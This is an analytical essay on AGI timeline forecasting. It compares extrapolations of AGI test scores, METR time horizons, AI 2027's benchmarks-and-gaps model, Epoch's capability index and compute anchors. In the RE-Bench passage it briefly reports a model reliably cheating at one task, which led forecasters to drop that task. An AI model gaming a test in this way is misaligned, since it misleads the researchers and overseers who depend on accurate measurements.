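Relabelling the total has a larger effect than changing the weights. The next table treats the same two scores in three ways. In the first row, the score grows by a constant factor, as revenue might. In the second, it grows by a constant number of points. The third uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of points scored to points missed. Log-odds are a natural choice for a test with a maximum score, because scores on such tests often flatten out near the top.

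| What stays constant | Score of 95% | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | April 2027 | mid-2027 |
| Points per month | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| Change in log-odds per month | August 2030 | never |

A forecaster cannot determine from two scores which row is right, because a straight line fits two points on any scale. The last row has no date for 100% because a perfect score has infinite log-odds. The date for 95% varies by more than three years across the rows.

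The test may also measure something different in a machine than in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, treats this as an open problem that the tests' long record with humans cannot settle. People who do well on one of these abilities tend to do well on the others, which is part of why psychologists combine them into one number. The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven, so that reason applies poorly to them.

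### Ability by ability

The scores for the ten abilities show where the 30 points came from. The last column gives a separate extrapolation for each ability, counting from August 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Months to full marks at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 29 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 12 |
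| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 87 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | no date |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | no date |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | no date |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 42 |

Ten of the 30 points gained came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks, so later systems cannot gain any more there. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where the score did not change between the two systems. If each ability kept its own rate and stopped at its maximum, the total would be about 74% in January 2029 and would never pass 77%.

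So the same data give 100% in January 2029 if the forecaster extrapolates the total score, but no arrival at all if the forecaster extrapolates each ability separately and then adds up the results. Neither forecast is very believable. The total can keep rising at the same pace only if new abilities start to improve as old ones reach their maximum scores. And an ability's score being the same in two systems is a poor reason to expect that it will never change.

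Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, also assesses each ability separately, but he estimates how hard each gap is to close instead of projecting the past rate of progress. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort AI advances into three sizes. The smallest are business-as-usual engineering. The next are "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and the largest are "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

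Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close nearly every gap, partly because of recent trends on narrower tests. On a subset of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On IntPhys 2, where a system has to judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised to see large improvements there, mainly because AI progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

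Memory storage is the exception, as they think it needs a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one. They call it the gap with the most uncertain timing. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

At a constant number of points per month, the score would reach 95% in August 2028, only four months before the date by which Khoja gives even odds of reaching it. The closeness of the two dates offers only limited reassurance. The other nine abilities are worth 90 points together, so no system can pass 95% without more than half marks for memory storage, and the two scores don't show when that will happen. Khoja's date rests on his judgement that a breakthrough is near, while the straight line assumes that points will keep coming at the same rate, whatever their source. His forecast has the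 advantage of quantifying its uncertainty, with a one-in-five chance that 95% comes after 2030.

### Penalising uneven profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total "could be misleading". A system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this concern into the formula. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati uses a family of averages in which an exponent p controls how far it can:

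M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, each as a percentage of its maximum. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For two abilities at 90 and 10, the three results are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

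On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.) The score rose 17 points in 29 months, so the remaining 76 points would take about 130 months at the same rate. It would reach 100% in May 2036, more than seven years later than the ordinary average would, although the tests and systems are the same. Rounding adds some uncertainty, because scores that round to 7% and 24% can give any date from autumn 2035 to early 2037.

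A forecaster who used the geometric mean would get no arrival date. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, and both systems score zero on memory storage, so the overall score is 0 in both 2023 and 2025. The rate of progress is therefore zero, and the time needed to gain the remaining 100 points is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

Fourati still reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Any zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each one with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on which number he picks. One a hundred times larger would raise the 16% to about 25%, and one a hundred times smaller would lower it to about 10%.

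The steps on this scale are also very unequal. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 1% and nothing else changed, its true geometric mean would go from 0 to about 39%. Raising the score from 1% to 100% would add only about 22 points more.

The coherence score is smoother, but it shares some of this. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. The ordinary average rises from 57% to 60%, while the coherence score, by Fourati's formula, rises from 24% to about 54%. The coherence score is meant to be conservative, but if GPT-5 had scored that 30% in 2025, extrapolating from GPT-4's 7% would give 100% around the end of 2027, more than a year before the date originally extrapolated from the ordinary average.

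GPT-5's zero is open to dispute. *A Definition of AGI* gives no credit for memory that comes from outside tools, such as searchable notes, because they hide a weakness in the system itself. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this line is arbitrary. The graders allowed reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which also uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable case that notes are a poor substitute for learning over weeks or months. Still, a more generous rule could move the coherence-based date by eight years without any change in the AI systems.

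Fourati supports his measure by comparing its scores with results on other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, which is closer to his 24% for the model than to 57%. His 7% for GPT-4 is close to the model's 6% on a hard collection of language tasks. But the percentage of puzzles a system solves depends on how hard the designers made them, so these matches are weak evidence. Fourati's own scores also depend on the choice of tests. When he applies his formula to 17 common AI benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released three months after GPT-5, gets 67%. Those benchmarks leave out lasting memory, so the difference between 24% and 67% should not be read as three months of progress. Fourati cautions that such a score cannot measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

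Penalising weak abilities still makes sense if a missing ability stops a system from doing a job. How large the penalty should be depends on the work that AI has to do, and cannot be derived from the formula.

### Scores for 2026 models

A third score could rule out some of these curves, but nobody seems to have published one. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses their 2025 table for its frontier model. Epoch AI's capabilities index covers 2026 models (Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June), but it combines other tests and has no fixed maximum.

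Only opinion and indirect evidence are available. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would beat GPT-5's 57%, especially on memory, when run inside software that lets it use tools and work on long tasks. He doubts that it would reach 100%, and suspects that even 100% would fall short of AGI because some abilities are hard to test. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja writes that newer models have made him more confident in his dates.

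Lasting memory still looks weak. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, says the model learns during a task but that this learning "dies with the run".

The best system of October 2026 should score about 71% if the total has kept rising by 30 points every 29 months, or about 66% if each ability has kept rising at its own rate, stopping at its maximum. That difference is small for a test that people grade by hand, so a new total might not show which extrapolation is better. The separate score for memory storage would be more informative, because even one point would be the first sign of progress in the ability that most of these dates depend on.

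## What counts as arrival

The dates in the last section were for reaching 95% or 100% on a test whose designers had defined what a perfect score means. Most forecasters have no such end point and must choose one.

### Two survey definitions

In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do every task and when it would be able to do every occupation. The forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, which shows how far wording alone can move a forecast. A later survey reportedly gave 2042 for tasks.

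In all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the date for automating every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for automating every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only when automation would be feasible.

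The two dates are 24 and 93 years after 2023. If respondents had extrapolated at one common rate, the second target would require almost four times as much progress as the first, even though the definitions describe nearly the same machines.

The survey also asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. More answers fell under computer and mathematical work than under any other category. Forecasters who use the time horizon expect nearly the opposite. They think coding will be automated early, as a step toward automating everything else.

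### The time horizon a milestone requires

METR chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, for its own extrapolation and got a central estimate of mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. One comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the same task would have to exceed humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The other is that new employees begin to complete their onboarding and become useful to the company after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the context of a workplace as they do.

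Neither reason is a strong basis for choosing one month. Kwa and colleagues point out that Ngo had general ability in mind, while METR's forecast is about software tasks at 50% success. According to their source on onboarding, it can last from a few weeks to more than a year, a range of about four doublings.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% success is enough or whether AI would need a 100-year horizon. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, a difference of 10.2 doublings. Those doublings would take 3.4 years at the doubling time of about four months that he sees in recent models, or 5.8 years at METR's long-run figure of 207 days.

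Forecasters who worked on the same model have disagreed almost as widely. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland's median estimate of the 80% horizon this requires was 10 years, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.

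The table starts from the 15-minute horizon they used for March 2025. It holds their median doubling time of 4.5 months constant and leaves out the rest of their model.

| Required 80% horizon (working time) | Doublings from 15 minutes | Years from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 year | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 6.1 |
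| 100 years | 19.6 | 7.4 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 8.7 |

The first and last rows show the ends of Lifland's 80% interval for the target, which differ by a factor of 14,400. Because the method counts doublings, their arrival dates differ by about five years. Lifland's and Jurkovic's median targets give dates 2.4 years apart in the table, but their simulations of this method both gave a median of 2027, because progress sped up in most runs and the extra doublings took little time.

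A task that would take a person 1,200 years is hard to picture. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who wrote a long critique of the model, at first took a thousand-year horizon to mean superintelligence, but revised that to "extremely powerful" after readers pointed out that some existing software already contains a thousand person-years of work.

Lifland's figure of 10 years also partly reflects a conversion between two ways of timing people. He thought six months would be enough for real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives. He raised this to 10 years for METR's scale, where the tasks are tidier and METR times people differently. An experiment by Kwa and colleagues suggests that such a correction can be large. On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems did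 about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

The arrival date depends on whose month of work is the target. Work that takes an experienced insider a month could take a contractor 5 to 18 months, so using the insider's month instead of the contractor's could add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at a four-month doubling time. The date also depends on the required success rate. METR's target is one month at 50%, and since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, requiring 80% would add another 8 to 10 months.

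Forecasters also change their minds about the target. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder (a milestone with no thirtyfold speed requirement) from three years to one. Reaching the shorter horizon takes log2(3), or about 1.6, fewer doublings, which directly moves the arrival date about six months earlier at a four-month doubling time.

The required horizon may depend on the growth curve. Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential trend, and when he tries a plain exponential instead, he is not sure he should keep the same required horizon. Switching curves changes what he takes a given horizon to mean. A forecaster who varies the rate but keeps the target fixed may therefore be combining inconsistent assumptions.

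By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project no longer relied on a required horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has each forecaster assign weights to three ways of anchoring the automated coder, and it includes a simple model of uplift (how much AI speeds up the people who use it). Kokotajlo had earlier called coding uplift a much better trend to extrapolate, if the data existed, because one could ask when every engineer would work ten times as fast. That target is easier to interpret than a horizon of one year or ten years, but uplift has a much shorter record of measurements.

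People can disagree about the date even when the target is precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings away, so AI would reach it in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

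The same groups almost agreed about the near future, with medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. The public's two medians imply one doubling in eight months, then a decade for the next one and a half doublings. Since everyone had the same target, the longer-term disagreement is about the rate or about whether the trend will last.

### From a benchmark to a job

An AI system with the required horizon on METR's tasks might still be unable to do a programmer's job. Real work is rarely scored automatically, and it often involves other people, limited resources and changing conditions. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asks why AI has automated so little if it can handle one-hour tasks, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. His reasons include that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and that the tasks in a job are hard to separate from one another.

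Kwa and colleagues tested part of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their results on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar speeds. If that continues, messiness delays arrival by a roughly fixed time without slowing the trend. Jurkovic estimated the delay from how much earlier AI had reached the same success rate on tidier tasks. The lag was 15 months for tasks shorter than an hour and 7 months for longer ones. However, even the messier tasks in METR's collection are tidier than much real work, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out slower progress there.

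Lifland and Jurkovic built their second model, "benchmarks and gaps", around this problem. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks that METR designed. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped one task because a model could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reliably cheated at it. On the remaining five, the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI result was about 0.6. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average.

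They then listed the abilities an AI would still lack after saturating RE-Bench, and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the pace of AI progress in 2024. Each milestone includes the abilities from the earlier ones, and the model adds up the times. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates. The table shows the medians in months.

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
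|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete coding projects of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
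| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many copies, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The intervals are very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for feedback loops runs from 0.8 to 45 months. Adding the medians also underestimates the median total, because the distributions have long upper tails. But the model shortens the total by assuming that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The resulting medians for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Since Lifland and FutureSearch used the same distribution for the date of saturation, their medians differ mainly because of what they expected to happen afterwards.

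The forecasters had the most data for the first gap and the cost and speed gap. For the first, they divided the required horizon by the horizon they expected at saturation, counted the doublings in that ratio and multiplied that number by a doubling time. For cost and speed, they used past declines in the price of a given level of AI performance.

The other estimates depend much more on judgement. To get from the first milestone to the second, an AI has to modify twice as many lines of code, in files 25 times as large. Lifland treated this as a fourfold increase in size, or two doublings, and allowed three months per doubling. He then halved the total from six months to three, because the code would grow while the other difficulties stayed the same. Finally, he divided and multiplied the three months by six to get an interval of 0.5 to 18 months.

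For feedback loops, Jurkovic started with how much AI gains on RE-Bench by making several attempts and keeping the one with the best score. He put this gain at 4 to 8 months of progress and guessed that it was a third of the whole gap, which makes the gap 12 to 24 months. He expected earlier milestones to have closed about half of that, leaving 6 to 12 months. But his median was 3 months, which is also shorter than the lags of 7 and 15 months he measured between messy and tidy tasks. He thought that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to vaguer ones, which is a reason to lower the estimate but not a reason to choose 3 months specifically.

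titotal's critique attacked both halves of the model. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and found that it reached 1.5 in 2026, but titotal discovered that the simulation never used this result. Each forecaster instead entered a personal estimate of the saturation date. The curve was fragile anyway, because it needs a maximum score, and Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed one of about 2.0. When titotal let the data choose the maximum, the fit put it close to the scores AI had already reached. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5 at all.

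Titotal objected that the gaps are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so nobody can check them. At least one was also inconsistent with the rest of the model. The estimate for engineering complexity assumed a doubling time of three months, but in the superexponential runs the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.2 months by then.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that forecasters should be free to adjust a fitted curve when they know something the data do not show. Reference solutions to the RE-Bench tasks score 1.0, so they saw no sense in accepting a curve that levels off at 0.5. They would have liked more empirical checks but saw no way to add them without leaving out factors that matter. They agreed that they should have explained the adjusted dates more clearly, and that the RE-Bench step was perhaps unnecessary because it predated METR's published time horizons.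 They also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

The reply is convincing about the maximum score. Including gaps that nobody can measure is also reasonable, since leaving one out amounts to estimating it at zero months. But titotal is right that the result is then mostly a sum of judgements, and a reader who sees a benchmark in the model's name could easily expect the result to rest on more data.

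Other critics think the judgements were too optimistic. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* roughly accepts the date for saturating RE-Bench but argues that an AI at that level might be very far from a superhuman coder in production. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at knowing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the original ones. A respondent there says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously insufficient for superhuman coding, but concedes that people once thought solving chess would require general intelligence. If the objection is right, the most important row in the table is "Other", where Lifland allowed 5.5 months and FutureSearch almost 15.

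Lifland preferred this model to a plain extrapolation because it lists the gaps explicitly, whereas the simpler method accounts for them only implicitly, by requiring a longer horizon. But when the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, it returned to a single required horizon, which now includes the allowance for messy, unfamiliar and poorly specified work.

### A scale with no mark for human level

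Epoch AI's capabilities index illustrates the problem of defining the target with few other complications. A statistical model gives each AI system a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. It predicts that a system will do better on a benchmark the further its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the newer GPT-5 at 150.

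The best score on the index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so the rate is well measured, but no score means "human level" or "automated coder". At that rate, each 15 points of uncertainty about the target score adds about a year of uncertainty to the arrival date.

Starting from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, AI would reach a milestone at 175 in 10 months at 15 points a year, or 11 months at 14. A milestone at 220 would take 3.8 years at the faster rate and 4.1 at the slower one. Moving the milestone from 175 to 220 therefore delays arrival by about three years, far more than the three months or so that the slower rate adds to the wait for 220.

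A forecaster might try to place the milestone on the index by converting from the time horizon. If the time horizon doubles three times a year and the index rises 14 to 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about five points. Kokotajlo's range from one month to 100 years would then span about 50 points, which is again 3.4 years of progress. The conversion therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty about when the milestone arrives.

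### Targets in computing power

Earlier forecasters often expressed the target as an amount of computing power, as Hans Moravec did when he compared computers with the brain. The most detailed attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on "biological anchors". Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her median forecast was about 2050.

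Each anchor is based on a different analogy with biology. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years). The highest is the computation all nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Of the four in between, one is based on the size of the human genome and three on training a neural network about as large as the brain. Those three differ in how long the network must run before its performance can be measured.

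Cotra gave 5% of the weight to the lifetime anchor, 10% to the evolution anchor, 10% to the genome anchor and 65% to the three neural network anchors. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough. Each anchor also had its own wide distribution.

The lowest and highest anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, or 56 doublings. The time needed to close that gap depends on the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Closing it takes 17 years if effective computing power grows tenfold every year, or 51 if it grows tenfold every three years, which is closer to what Cotra assumed. Developers have since trained models with more than 10^24 operations without producing transformative AI, so the simple lifetime figure was too low, but ruling it out removes very little of the range.

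Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, replaces the biology with measurements of language models. These models learn by predicting text, and their errors shrink predictably as developers use more computing power. Some error remains because human writing is not fully predictable, but the excess above that minimum can keep falling. The smaller the excess, the more text a judge must read to tell that a machine wrote it. The Direct Approach estimates how much computing power would make a machine's writing indistinguishable from a person's over, for example, the length of a scientific paper. An AI that could do this could presumably also do the thinking that goes into such a paper.

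The width of the answer follows from the mathematics. Let C be the computing power used in training and k the length of text that a judge needs. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, the excess error is proportional to about C^(−0.154) when developers divide C optimally between a larger model and more data. The length k is inversely proportional to the excess error, so

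k ∝ C^0.154, and therefore C ∝ k^6.5

A text ten times as long requires about three million times as much computing power, so a forecaster who cannot say whether the relevant text is 1,000 or 10,000 words long is unsure of the requirement by that same factor. Human judges also need more text than a perfect judge would, but nobody knows well how much more, and this uncertainty about length also produces a much larger uncertainty about computing power. Epoch AI treats the resulting requirement as an upper bound, since developers may find ways to reach the same abilities with less computing power than imitating human writing would take.

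The time horizon also measures length, but extra length has taken far less time to gain on that scale. A tenfold longer horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months each. In the Direct Approach, a tenfold longer text would take 6.5 years even if effective computing power grew tenfold every year. The two lengths differ, since a machine can complete a task without writing exactly as a person would. Still, anyone who had used text length to predict the time horizon would have expected much slower progress than METR has measured.

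The AI Futures Project now estimates the computing power an automated coder needs by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The forecaster's uncertainty about the target then spans about ten doublings of the horizon instead of 56 doublings of computing power. This narrower range depends on a trend in one collection of software tasks and on the assumption that an AI with a long enough horizon on those tasks could do the job.

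## How well the starting point is known

Estimates of a single AI system's time horizon can differ by three or four doublings, depending on the success rate required, whose working time is used as the human time, and how tidy the tasks are. Forecasters disagree more about the target, by as much as ten doublings. The starting point should be much better known, because anyone with access to today's systems can set them tasks and count the successes.

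If the true horizon is half the measured one, AI needs one more doubling to reach a given target. That delays the arrival date by four months at the recent pace, or seven at the pace since 2019. An eightfold error is three doublings, or 12 to 21 months.

### The success rate

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The table compares this gap with the gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from a later version of the task set.

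| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doublings apart | Months at 4 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 2.5 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 3.8 | 15 | 27 |

A forecaster whose target requires 80% success has to start from the 80% horizon. If the target is one month (167 working hours) and the doubling time is four months, starting from Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes gives an arrival date of autumn 2028. Starting from its 50% horizon by mistake gives August 2027.

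The gap would be a fixed delay if both horizons grew at the same speed. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times, 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon. But in the newer figures, the 50% horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a forecaster who cares about reliability should not assume that the gap will stay the same.

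A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a system always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the system again would help only with the mixed third, so much of the gap between 50% and 80% consists of kinds of task that the system can't yet do at all.

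Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. Extending Opus 4.5's fitted curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, which is implausible because several 2024 models succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks of up to 30 seconds. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Whose working hours

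METR compared contractors with the staff who maintained its code. The staff fixed real problems as part of their work, and contractors then tried some of the same problems. The staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's proposed change, from 0 for a solution that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept unchanged. Times for both groups are available for only four problems.

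| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step that stops with an error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 |
| Missing reweighting in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 5.6 | 93 |
| One half of a two-part problem | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 |
| Comments in ten program files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 |

The contractor's solution to the reweighting problem scored only 0.25, so a finished one would have taken longer.

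GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same problems, and the last problem in the table shows why the contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. Writing the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes at the time, so on a typical success curve it should have completed a five-minute task about 85% of the time and a 93-minute task about a third of the time. None of the three models solved the problem in about 30 attempts.

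METR's horizons are therefore closer to the time a newcomer would need than to the time an experienced employee would need. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues put the contractors' times at 5 to 18 times the maintainers'. If that range holds generally, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. A forecast of when AI will handle a month of an experienced employee's work would then need an extra 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take 16 to 29 months at the slower pace or 9 to 17 months at the faster one.

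But the ratios may not hold for longer tasks. In all four cases the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, and the ratio was much lower for the 20-minute problem than for the five-minute ones. We would expect this if contractors spent a little over an hour learning the code and then worked at nearly the same speed as maintainers. An extra 80 minutes on a task that takes a contractor eight hours is a quarter of a doubling, or one to two months of progress. Learning enough for a month-long project surely takes more than 80 minutes, so the right correction is probably between a fixed 80 minutes and the full ratio, but four pairs of times are too few to narrow it down.

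### Messier work

Kwa and colleagues gave each of their longer tasks a messiness score, one point for each of 16 properties it had. The properties include a limited resource, mistakes the AI can't undo, opponents who exploit weaknesses, unclear scoring, and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

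Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Near the 50% mark, doubling a task's length lowers success by about 15 percentage points on a typical curve. One point of messiness has about the same effect as half a doubling of task length, or two to four months of progress at the trend rate. Extending the same line to a task six points messier than average gives almost no chance of success at a length where AI usually succeeds half the time. The line is not reliable that far out, but a great deal of valuable work is about that messy.

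The estimate may exaggerate the penalty, because the researchers picked properties that they expected to trouble the models of the time. Making a task messier for people can apparently even help a model. In one experiment, the researchers gave meaningless names to the files in a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had referred to the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed.

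Messiness seems to have lowered AI performance more than it slowed improvement. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the tidier half. However, the longer tasks in METR's collection also tended to be messier. If a month of real work is messier than an hour, the delay from messiness will grow as AI approaches a one-month horizon.

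Newer data from inside OpenAI also suggest a lower starting point. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 coding agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A success curve through those two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. In the spring, METR had put the 50% point for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The difference is almost three doublings, or 11 to 20 months of progress.

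The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times, and because the success rate varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. But the gap is more striking because OpenAI's agents benefited from several months of extra progress.

### How METR timed people

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's data on how long the tasks take people are too poor to support any conclusion. METR had about three successful attempts per task, from engineers it found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so most people earned more by working slowly. Witkin also points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and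 thinks METR should have made that its main result.

METR did not comment before the article appeared, but on its results page it concedes part of the criticism. It says the times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people timed lacked context. A reader replied in a comment on the article that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict how far its results will carry over to other work. He cited a later METR study that found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels.

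Witkin leaves out another effect of the pay scheme. Kwa and colleagues write that it encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR then averaged only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are.

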